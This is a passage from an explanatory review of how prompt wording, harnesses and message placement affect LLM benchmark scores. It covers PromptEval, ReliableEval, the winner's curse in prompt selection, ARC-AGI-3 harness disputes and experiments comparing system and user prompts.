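Parupudi reports that an item's instability correlates modestly (0.28) with its discrimination, meaning how well the item separates strong models from weak ones. Parupudi uses this to answer the objection that the unstable items are just the hard ones. The correlation is also a reason to keep the unstable items, since leaving them out removes many of the items that are best at telling models apart.

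Parupudi acknowledges that the stable sets are small and does not claim that neighbouring models are equally good. For nine of the pairs, the confidence interval for the gap had to include zero whatever the results, because any disagreements all went the same way.

A more useful test is how often the lower-ranked model overtakes the higher one across the grid. Here are five of the 11 pairs.

| Higher under the reference | Lower under the reference | Lead (points) | Items stable for both | Configurations that reverse the order |
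|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 | 230 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 4B | 5.2 | 72 | 1 of 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.8 | 75 | 8 of 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | 1.3 | 336 | 19 of 26 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Qwen3 14B | 0.1 | 158 | 21 of 26 |

Mixtral 8x7B did not score below Llama 3.2 3B in any of the 26 configurations, which is good evidence for that order. The two still tie on the stable items, as every other pair does. The order of Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 14B depends almost entirely on the configuration. These counts are only a rough guide because many configurations differ only in option order, so they provide much less evidence than 26 unrelated prompts would.

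Shortening a benchmark increases the number of models that can come first, depending on the configuration. When Parupudi cut the benchmark to 100 random items, an average of 5.1 models came first under at least one configuration, up from four on the full benchmark. With the 100 most discriminating items, the average was 5.7. Most of the increase comes from having fewer items, which makes the rankings depend more on chance.

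### Choosing prompts that favour one model

A leaderboard can also let developers choose their own prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) studies this with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can compare texts by meaning, for example to find documents relevant to a search. Many of these models accept a short instruction describing the task, and MTEB, a widely used benchmark for them, lets developers set that instruction.

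The researchers tested six small open models on 11 datasets, with about 40 machine-written instructions for each. They combined the results with a Borda count, which gives a model points according to its rank on each task. They then recalculated the leaderboard using different prompts.

Any of the six models could come first if it got its best prompt on every task and the others got their worst, even bge-small, which came last with the default prompts. This is an upper limit on what prompt selection can do. Developers don't control the prompts used for other models on a public leaderboard, though someone publishing their own comparison could control all of them.

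More realistically, a developer might pick the best prompts for one model and leave the other models on their defaults. Doing this moved bge-large from fifth place to third. A developer can have the same effect without intending to mislead anyone, simply by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

The published scores of most of the models were above the median for their prompts, as such selection would produce. But the default prompts did not always help. On a tweet sentiment test, the published scores of the three BGE models were near the bottom of their ranges.

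Giving every model the same prompt removes the freedom to choose one for each model, but the shared prompt may suit one model better than the others. Letting each developer tune the prompt is fair only if they all put similar effort into tuning and report results on items they didn't use for it.

### When the set-up changes as well as the prompt

The same problem arises with the software around a model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people playing for the first time.

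In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes two ways it runs models on its test. The standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and lets them carry forward only the notes they write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

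In September 2026, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores under both.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effect of reasoning effort also depended on the harness. Changing the effort setting moved the score by up to 45 points under the standard harness but by only about 3 with the adapter.

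*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent with the adapter in November. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 70.3 percent, almost 9 points behind the 79 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Comparing Astra's 100 with Claude's 79 reverses the order, but only Astra had the advantage of an adapter. A fair comparison with adapters would also need a score for Claude with Anthropic's own features.

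According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, one widely repeated comparison mixed scores in this way, setting GPT-6 Astra's adapter score against the standard score of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which harness was appropriate after Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under the official one, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old context instead. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. A shared interface treats models alike, but it can disadvantage a model built to rely on its earlier reasoning.

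None of this is prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, because the adapter gives a model access to reasoning that it would otherwise lose, while a paraphrase only rewords the same information. Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 95.4 percent without any change to the model. Part of the rise came because the researchers took the games that scored below 80, reran them at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result.

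ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels each one. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter score is more useful for estimating how well a model could perform for a customer who uses its developer's tools.

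## Estimating performance over many prompts with few model calls

Running 100 prompt templates on a benchmark of 10,000 items takes a million calls per model. Researchers can estimate much of the same information from a few percent of those calls.

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the full calculation in *DOVE*. They took 7,800 multiple-choice items and varied the option labels (6 kinds), the separators between options (7), the option order (6), the wording of the instruction (13) and whether the prompt contained worked examples (2). These choices give 6,552 variants of each item, or about 51 million calls per model. Running five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters took about 5,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost at least $25,000 to rent. The researchers published all of the roughly 250 million outputs.

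### Producing prompt variants

Evaluators write variants by hand, generate them with rules, or ask a language model for paraphrases. The DOVE researchers wrote and checked the 13 instructions themselves and used rules for the other changes. Rules take little effort to apply, and a change such as replacing a comma with a semicolon rarely alters the task. But rules cannot reword a question the way a person would, so evaluators often use language models for that.

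*PromptSuite* (Habba, Dahan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free tool that combines rules with language models. The tool splits a prompt into four parts, which an evaluator can change separately.

| Part | Example | Changes besides spacing, capitals, punctuation and typos |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Answer the following question" | Model-written paraphrases |
| Prompt format | The labels "Question:" and "Answer:" | None |
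| Worked examples | Other questions with their answers | Which examples appear, how many and in what order |
| Item | "Who wrote Romeo and Juliet?" | Extra text on the same topic |

Changing one part of the prompt at a time can show where a model is sensitive. Swapping the worked examples changed Llama 3.3 70B's score a lot on GPQA-Diamond but hardly at all on other tasks.

GPT-4o mini's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 20 to 50 percent across PromptSuite's variants, but each score comes from only 50 items. If each answer independently had a 35 percent chance of being right, the scores of 25 equally good prompts would still span about 26 points by chance.

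The choice of variants can also exaggerate sensitivity. In DOVE, OLMo's accuracy on 100 HellaSwag items ranged from 1 to 99 percent. But some of DOVE's option orders always put the correct answer first, and others always put it last. A model that chose the first option every time would score 100 percent under one order and zero under the other. OLMo's range may therefore mostly reflect a preference for one position, and most of that effect would not show up in an ordinary benchmark that mixes the positions.

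### Checking that variants preserve the task

A paraphrase that changes the question can make a stable model look unstable. For PromptSuite, two people reviewed 100 model-written paraphrases of instructions and found that 96 percent kept the meaning. One of the other four replaced "sentiment" with "emotional tone", which is ambiguous in a task about whether a review is positive or negative.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) put model-written paraphrases through three filters. The first removed paraphrases that shared too many words with the original. An LLM judge then checked that both versions asked for the same information, and a smaller model checked that each version implied the other. Human reviewers agreed with the filters on 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the benchmark.

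Agreement was lowest on GSM8K, so the researchers tried a stricter check on that dataset, requiring a second judge to approve each paraphrase. They then measured how often the result under the original wording differed from the majority result across wordings.

| Model | One judge | GPT-5 as second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

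Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. That holds for Llama 3 8B, but a stricter filter lowered the rate by about a third for GPT-4.1 and by half for GPT-4.1 mini. These stronger models make few mistakes of their own on GSM8K, so faulty paraphrases may have caused much of their apparent instability.

Automatic checks can also fail badly. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested models that control robots, using paraphrases that had passed an LLM judge and a text-similarity filter. One of the researchers reviewed 240 of the paraphrases and judged that 78 (32 percent) changed the robot's task. This was one person's opinion under a strict rule, but even half that error rate would seriously distort a measure of sensitivity.

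Text similarity alone is a weak check of whether two prompts ask for the same thing. "Which option is correct?" and "Which option is incorrect?" are almost identical but have different answers. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) therefore also asked three people whether each pair of prompts required the same task. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) made the model list every word it replaced, so that a reviewer could check the replacements quickly.

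### PromptEval

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, proposed PromptEval, a method for estimating a model's score under every template in a fixed pool. The full results would form a grid with a row for each item and a column for each template, where a cell contains 1 if the model gets that item right under that template and 0 if not. PromptEval evaluates the model on a small share of the cells and predicts the rest.

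The first step is to choose which cells (pairs of a template and an item) to run. The software repeatedly picks the template with the fewest runs so far and pairs it with the least-used item not yet run with that template. Every template and every item therefore gets about the same number of runs. Choosing cells at random would leave some templates with hardly any results.

The second step is to fit a statistical model to the results. In its simplest form, the probability that the model gets item $i$ right under template $j$ is

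$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is higher for templates that work better and $\beta_i$ is higher for harder items. For example, a template with $\theta = 1$ has a 73 percent chance of success on an item with $\beta = 0$ and a 27 percent chance on an item with $\beta = 2$. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of students. Fitting it takes a few seconds on a laptop.

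With 200 calls and 100 templates, each template gets only two answers, so a separate estimate of each $\theta_j$ would be very noisy. The more advanced versions of PromptEval calculate $\theta_j$ from features of the template, such as the number of colons and line breaks, or from an embedding of its text. Results from one template then improve the estimates for similar templates.

The third step is to fill in the missing cells and average each column. With $N$ items, the estimated score of template $j$ is

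$$\hat S_j = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \text{ run}} Y_{ij} + \sum_{i \text{ not run}} \hat p_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a benchmark has five items and the evaluator runs two of them under a template. The model gets one right and one wrong. If the predicted probabilities of a correct answer on the other three are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the estimated score is (1 + 0 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3)/5, or 56 percent.

Finally, the software computes quantiles of the estimated scores. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

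#### Accuracy and assumptions

The researchers tested PromptEval on three benchmarks for which they already had the full grid of results: MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY. The data for the last two came from Mizrahi and colleagues. With 200 calls, about 1 percent of the grid for a typical task, the versions of PromptEval that use template features usually estimated the median accurately. The 5th and 95th percentiles needed more calls.

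For MMLU as a whole, PromptEval estimated the quantiles over 100 templates well with as many calls as two full runs of a single template. The researchers suggest a budget of two to four full runs in general, which for the benchmark of 10,000 items is 20,000 to 40,000 calls instead of a million. PromptEval also did better than averaging each template's observed results, but by less with 20 templates than with 100.

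The simple formula assumes that a template that helps with one item helps with all of them, so it leaves out the item-prompt interactions in Messing's equation. These interactions partly cancel out in a template's total score, so PromptEval can still estimate that score well. Its predictions for individual cells are much less reliable for identifying which items flip or counting how many items the model gets right under every template.

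PromptEval's estimates provably approach the true values as the numbers of items and templates grow, provided that its formula is correct. The method also needs right-or-wrong results, so evaluators have to convert other grades with a cut-off. Its estimates cover only the templates in the pool, so if those are all similar, the estimated range will be too narrow, even if it is accurate for that pool.

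PromptEval can also test the instructions given to an LLM judge. The researchers wrote 100 versions of a judge's instructions and used PromptEval to estimate the scores of four similarly able models from 2 percent of the possible calls. In the full data, the models' ranking changed under 36 percent of the versions.

### Fifteen models under 100 MMLU templates

To test PromptEval on MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models from 2024 or earlier on all 57 subjects with 100 templates. The templates differed only in separators, spacing and similar details.

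Each model's overall MMLU score varied fairly little across templates, and Llama 3 70B Instruct came first under every one. Within a single subject, however, most models had an average spread of about 10 points. Overall scores varied less partly because a template that helps in one subject can hurt in another, and these effects cancel out in the overall score.

If scores over 100 templates have a 10-point spread and follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is only about 2 points, so most templates score within 2 points of the average.

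No template worked best for every model. The researchers used Kendall's $W$ to measure how similar the 15 models' template rankings were in each subject, and the highest value was only about 0.25. Most models' rankings also changed from subject to subject. The main exception was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B, which had a $W$ of 0.45 across subjects, and its highest-ranked template put commas between almost all the words. An evaluator therefore can't solve the problem by using one good template for every model.

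### ReliableEval

PromptEval starts with a fixed pool of templates. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) address how many prompts an evaluator needs to draw from a much larger set. They call an evaluation reliable if the average and variance of the sample's scores are each within a margin $\epsilon$ of their true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. They suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so the sample average should be within 1 percentage point of the true average at least 90 percent of the time.

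The evaluator first runs a reference model under a large number of random prompts, such as 100, and treats the results as the truth. The software then draws many smaller sets from those 100 and checks how far their averages are from the average of all 100. The recommended number of prompts is

$$n^* = \min\{\,n : \text{95th percentile of } |\bar s_n - \bar s_{100}| \le 0.01\,\}$$

where $\bar s_n$ is the average score under $n$ randomly chosen prompts. The variance has to pass the same test. The evaluator then runs every model under $n^*$ prompts and shows the results as a box plot, with the median and the middle half of the scores.

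This method can recommend too few prompts because it draws the smaller sets from the same 100 prompts it uses to estimate the true average. A set of 90 will always have an average close to that of all 100, even if 100 prompts are too few. The table assumes bell-shaped errors and compares the number of prompts the method would recommend with the number needed for a 90 percent chance of getting within 1 point of the true average.

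| Standard deviation across prompts | Prompts needed | Prompts the rule recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 11 | 14 |
| 5 points | 68 | 50 |
| 10 points | 271 | 80 |

The rule gives a slightly larger sample than stable models need, because it uses the 95th percentile, but a much too small one for very sensitive models. It is safer to estimate the standard deviation $\sigma$ from a first batch of prompts and use $n = (1.645\,\sigma/\epsilon)^2$.

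The 0.01 margin for the variance is also too loose to be useful. A standard deviation of 5 percentage points is a variance of only 0.0025, so an estimate of zero would still be within the margin.

Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond and SimpleQA. The models' scores often overlapped, so the choice of prompt could change which model came first. On SimpleQA, each new prompt also came with a new random set of 1,000 questions, so some of the variation in scores comes from the questions. The number of prompts needed varied by model and benchmark.

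Llama 3.3 70B, the reference model, cost $420 to run, while the others cost $60 to $100 each. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many prompts as the 70B model, so it could provide a cheap, conservative estimate of how many prompts to use. But that comparison covers only two models from one family.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used ReliableEval's approach to rewording. Qwen3 14B wrote up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, making 2,131 prompts per model. It repeatedly failed to rewrite two questions, so the researchers reworded those with a fixed rule that swapped neighbouring names joined by "and".

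ReliableEval works with any score, while PromptEval needs right-or-wrong results. But ReliableEval runs every chosen prompt on every item, so 14 prompts on 10,000 items would take 140,000 calls. For right-or-wrong tests, an evaluator could combine the methods by drawing a large random pool of prompts and using PromptEval to estimate their scores. Variance components, covered in the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability*, can help the evaluator decide whether to use the remaining calls on more items or more prompts.

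### Finding the best prompt

A developer who will use one fixed template needs to know which template is best. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably an evaluator can find it. They wrote 20 prompts for GSM8K and 20 for MMLU, varying the wording, reasoning advice and answer format. They ranked the prompts in each set on five random samples of items.

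The table shows the results with 200 items per sample. The correlation measures how similar the rankings were from one sample to another.

| Model | Benchmark | Rank correlation | Different winners in five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3 mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3 mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
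| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

Most of the correlations are high because bad prompts stay near the bottom of the ranking. The good prompts have similar scores, so small changes in the sample reorder them. If two equally good prompts give different results on 20 percent of items, the gap between their scores on 200 items has a standard error of 3.2 points. A lead of 1 or 2 points is therefore weak evidence that one prompt is better. Choosing the worse of two nearly equal prompts does little harm.

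Du and colleagues tried a rule for selecting prompts that subtracts a penalty from the average score of any prompt whose scores vary a lot between samples. Compared with choosing the prompt with the highest average, the rule improved accuracy on a new sample in 6 of 18 tests, lowered it in 4 and made no difference in 8. The largest gain was for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with 50 items, from 22.8 to 31.2 percent.

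An evaluator can choose the best option labels, separator and wording separately, averaging over everything else each time. In the DOVE results, this found better prompts than choosing the combination with the highest observed score, probably because each average draws on far more results than any single combination has. Choosing the highest-scoring combination became reliable only after tens of millions of results.

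### Why the winning score is too high

The prompt with the highest score is usually good, but chance has often raised its score. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70 percent, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will average about 73.7 percent. The prompt that earned it will average 70 percent on new items.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it happens even though choosing a prompt does not change the model's parameters. It happens because the evaluator uses the same lucky results both to choose the prompt and to report its score, not because the model has memorized the test items.

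Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. They tuned prompts for 11 open models with two search methods and kept a shortlist of 6 or 10 prompts each time. When they used the same items to choose the best prompt and to report its score, the results were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference, depending on the subject and search method.

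Those gaps overstate the inflation. They are measured against a weighted average over the whole shortlist, in which a prompt that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5 percent more weight. Much of the gap is therefore the best prompt's real advantage over an average one. When Zhang and colleagues chose the best prompt on half of the items and scored it on the other half, the reported scores fell by only 0.7 to 0.9 points on average over ten random splits. This drop is a better estimate of the inflation for a short list of prompts and more than 1,000 items.

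The inflation is larger when there are fewer items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own prompts, chose the rewrite that scored best on 8 to 256 items, and tested it on 600 others. The inflation was about as large as expected from sampling noise, so an evaluator can estimate it in advance.

PromptEval does not remove the winner's curse. If an evaluator runs every prompt on every item, PromptEval's highest estimate is the same as the ordinary highest score. To correct for this, the International Network advises scoring the chosen prompt on a second set of items. This takes few extra model calls because only that prompt has to be run. But an evaluator who sees the second score and then tries more prompts needs a new set of items.

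### What to report

A benchmark's original prompt can give an unusual result. In DOVE, Mistral 7B scored more than one standard deviation above its average on 35 of 57 MMLU subjects when given the original prompt. A report based on several prompts should give enough detail for readers to tell what the score represents. The following example is for an imaginary model.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
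| Prompt population | Paraphrases of the instruction with random option orders; GPT-5 wrote the paraphrases and two people checked them |
| Number of variants | 100 templates and 5,000 items, with 20,000 of the 500,000 combinations run |
| Average | 74% |
| Quantiles | 5th percentile 70%, median 74%, 95th percentile 77% |
| Scoring rule | An LLM judge compares the written reply with the answer key; unreadable replies count as wrong |
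| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval for the average of 73% to 75%, treating both items and prompts as samples |

The prompt population matters most because every other number depends on it. A 95th percentile over paraphrases is little evidence of what a better prompting strategy could achieve. Quantiles are easier to compare between studies than the spread, which tends to grow with the number of prompts. If the evaluator also reports a best prompt, its score should come from items not used to choose it.

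Some evaluators decide the number of runs as they go. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of reporting standards for software engineering research, recommends starting with a small number and continuing until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. The report should then state the target precision and whether the evaluator reached it.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) also recommends stating the decoding settings and publishing the model's outputs for every input. With those outputs, other researchers can apply a different scoring rule or sensitivity measure without running the model again. PromptEval's tests on BIG-bench Hard and LMENTRY were possible because Mizrahi and colleagues had published their model outputs.

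## System prompts compared with user prompts

The methods described so far mostly treat a prompt as one block of text, but a chat model receives the system prompt and the user prompt as separate messages. To compare a model's sensitivity to the two, an evaluator has to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of which message contains it.

### How two messages become one text

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, so software has to join the messages first. It does this with a chat template, a layout that comes with the model and is separate from the prompt template an evaluator writes for a benchmark. A typical chat template puts the parts in this order:

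1. a marker that opens the system message, the system prompt, and a closing marker
2. a marker that opens the user's message, the user prompt, and a closing marker
3. a marker that opens the model's reply

The model receives the system prompt and the user prompt as one text, with different markers around each, and continues from the last marker. The system prompt comes first. In most chat models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the question cannot affect how the model processes the system prompt.

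Some models' chat templates have no system slot, so the software puts the system text at the top of the user's message. Moving an instruction from the system prompt to the user prompt then changes very little. Other templates insert a default system prompt when the evaluator leaves the slot empty.

The markers get their meaning from training. Developers train a model on conversations in which the system prompt sets the rules and the user makes requests, and they can reward it for obeying the system prompt when the two conflict. If the system prompt requires replies in French and the user asks for English, a model trained this way should reply in French. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes the order of priority OpenAI publishes for its models, in which OpenAI's own instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Models do not always follow such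 an order, particularly in long conversations.

Most benchmark prompts contain no conflicting instructions. "Answer with one letter" means the same thing in the system prompt as in the user prompt, so the order of priority between them gives no obvious reason for the score to change when the instruction is moved. The score may still change, and *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) suggests two possible causes. Early tokens may have more influence on everything that follows, and training data may usually put a given kind of text in the same place.

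### Moving text and rewording it

Researchers have run several different experiments under the heading of system and user prompts.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving text | The slot that holds an instruction | The wording | The effect of placement |
| Varying the system prompt | The wording in the system slot | The user prompt | Sensitivity to the system prompt |
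| Varying the user prompt | The wording in the user slot | The system prompt | Sensitivity to the user prompt |

The effect of moving an instruction between the system prompt and the user prompt doesn't predict the effect of rewording it in either place. Suppose a model scores 80 percent with the instruction in either prompt, so placement has no effect. Rewording the instruction might still vary the score from 60 to 90 percent in the system prompt, but only from 78 to 82 percent in the user prompt.

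### Moving rules and definitions

In *Prompt Design at Scale* (July 2026), Eliav asked five models to write short essays that followed between 10 and 160 rules at once. The rules covered things like the number of paragraphs, the closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. Eliav put the same block of rules either in the system prompt or in the user prompt before the essay task, and left the system prompt empty when the rules were in the user prompt.

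With 80 or more rules, almost no essay followed all of them. The placement results for 160 rules therefore report the share of individual rules that the models followed.

| Model | Essays obeying all of 10 rules | Essays obeying all of 40 rules | Change in rules followed when 160 rules move to the user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 12% | +6.6 points |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 10% | +5.1 points |
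| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 24% | No clear effect |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 9% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 31% | −8.7 points |

Neither the system prompt nor the user prompt was better for all the models, and the two Qwen models did better with opposite placements. With 160 rules, placement mattered more in the four models with a clear effect than the choice between plain text and markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists.

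The smaller effects are less certain than they look. Each slot had 80 essays with 160 rules each, or 12,800 checks. Eliav's confidence intervals are narrow enough to detect a 1.8-point difference only if the checks are independent. But a lapse halfway through an essay will break many rules together, so the true uncertainty is larger, and the Qwen 27B result could easily be noise.

Some of Gemini's replies contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of its reasoning as it checked the rules. If that happened more often when the rules were in the user prompt, it would explain part of Gemini's drop. Few real prompts contain 160 rules, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary benchmark instructions.

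Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested something closer to a normal task instruction by putting identical category definitions in either the system prompt or the user prompt. The models had to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load" gives a conclusion and then a reason. The four categories had invented names such as "tomil" and "varek", so a model could not do the task without the definitions. Lin ran each version five times.

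| Model | Reasoning | Definitions in system prompt | Definitions in user prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 91.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Off | 89.6% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 83.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 100% | 96.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 52.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 lost 23 points when the definitions moved to the user prompt, but only with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it got every item right in both placements. Reasoning may remove the effect of placement, or it may have made the task too easy to show one. The gaps of about 6 points for Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet amount to around three items and might not appear with a different set of messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the text in the user prompt in both Eliav's test and Lin's, which suggests that its gap may be real.

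Reformatting the definitions without moving them could also affect accuracy. When Lin kept them in the system prompt but wrote them as JSON, GPT-5.4's accuracy without reasoning fell from 91.3 to 78.8 percent. This drop was about half as large as the one from moving the definitions between the system and user prompts.

Lin also tested a third place for instructions, the schema that specifies which fields a model's output must contain. When the system prompt held the right definitions and the schema held the wrong ones, Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 52.5 to 7.1 percent. This is well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the model was evidently following the schema. GPT-5.5 fell from 100 to 73 percent, while the score of GPT-5.4 without reasoning did not fall. Giving the system prompt priority over the user therefore does not determine how a model treats text from other sources,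 such as a schema.

### Moving worked examples

Cobbina and Zhou put the same block of five worked examples in four different places in the prompt. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks, including classification, mathematics and summarizing. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU.

| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
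| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of user prompt, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of user prompt, after the question | 45.2% |
| No examples | 33.6% |

Performance here depended on whether the examples came before or after the question, and hardly at all on whether they were in the system prompt or the user prompt. The three positions before the question showed no statistically significant differences from one another, and all three did far better than the one after it.

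Part of the drop may come from the format of the replies. An average of 33.6 percent without examples is very low for a group that includes 70-billion-parameter models, which suggests that many replies were in a format the scoring software didn't accept. Examples placed after the question may fail to teach the model that format, or may lead it to answer the last example instead of the question.

On other tasks, the best position for the examples varied. Qwen 1.5B usually did best with them in the system prompt, and Llama 3 70B with them at the start of the user prompt. Individual answers also changed more than the averages did. On AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, moving the examples changed up to 45.5 percent of Qwen 1.5B's answers. Larger models generally changed fewer answers, though not on every task.

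An evaluator can also present the examples as an earlier conversation, with each question in a user message and each answer in a message from the model. *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that this layout, together with a system prompt, scored best in most of its general language tests. Putting the same examples, answers included, in the user prompt lowered scores for Llama models.

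### Demographic information in each slot

Neumann and colleagues tested whether a model's descriptions of people depend more on who the user is when that information comes from the system prompt than when it comes from the user prompt. They used 50 demographic labels, such as "socialist" and "Christian", and six commercial models from 2024. Each model wrote about every group for every kind of user, and a separate program rated how negative the text was.

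If $s_{ij}$ is the negativity of the description of group $j$ written for audience $i$, the measure of bias for that group is

$$B_j = \max_i s_{ij} - \min_i s_{ij}$$

This is the spread from earlier sections, calculated across audiences instead of prompt templates. The researchers averaged the spread over the 50 groups for each slot, then subtracted the user-prompt average from the system-prompt average. A positive number means that the audience had more influence when named in the system prompt than in the user prompt.

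| Developer | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |

The difference was larger in the bigger model of every pair. For example, when the system prompt included the information that the user was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo that perpetuates economic inequality". When this information was in the user prompt instead, the model described centrists neutrally as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

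However, the two prompts were worded differently. The user prompt contained only "I am" followed by the label. The system prompt told the model that it was talking to such a person and instructed it to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction invites the model to adopt the user's point of view, and could by itself produce much of the difference. Larger models may also follow the instruction more faithfully, which would be another explanation for the results by size. Using the full wording in both prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the instruction.

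The researchers also had the models rank four cases for a scarce resource, such as an organ transplant, in 40 scenarios. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, naming the audience in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the default order than naming it in the user prompt. The paper is inconsistent about whether the rankings from the two placements differed more in larger models. When the prompts only hinted at the user's identity through habits and tastes, the larger models' rankings moved further with the hint in the user prompt than in the system prompt. The evidence that size strengthens the effect of the system prompt therefore comes mainly from the descriptions.

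### Different system prompts for the same questions

*p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) held the questions fixed and varied the system prompt. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and from training tasks for IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 system prompts for each benchmark and answered every question 128 times with each prompt, enough to separate real differences between system prompts from chance.

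The choice of system prompt produced more variance than chance did on individual IFBench tasks, but less on individual AIME problems. This makes sense because a system prompt that stresses exact compliance directly helps a model follow instructions, while general advice doesn't supply the key step of a hard proof or calculation.

When Gao and colleagues then averaged the scores over more items, the ratio of the variance between system prompts to the variance due to chance fell on AIME. A system prompt that helped with some problems tended to hurt on others, so the prompts' average scores became closer. If the same system prompts had been better on every item, the ratio would have grown steadily, because the variance due to chance is inversely proportional to the number of items, while the variance between prompts would not have shrunk.

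On IFBench the ratio stayed level, which the researchers take as a sign that the same system prompts help on most tasks. But we would expect a level ratio if each task favoured different system prompts at random, with no tendency for the gains and losses to offset each other. The measurements support the narrower conclusion that preferences for system prompts conflict more on AIME than on IFBench.

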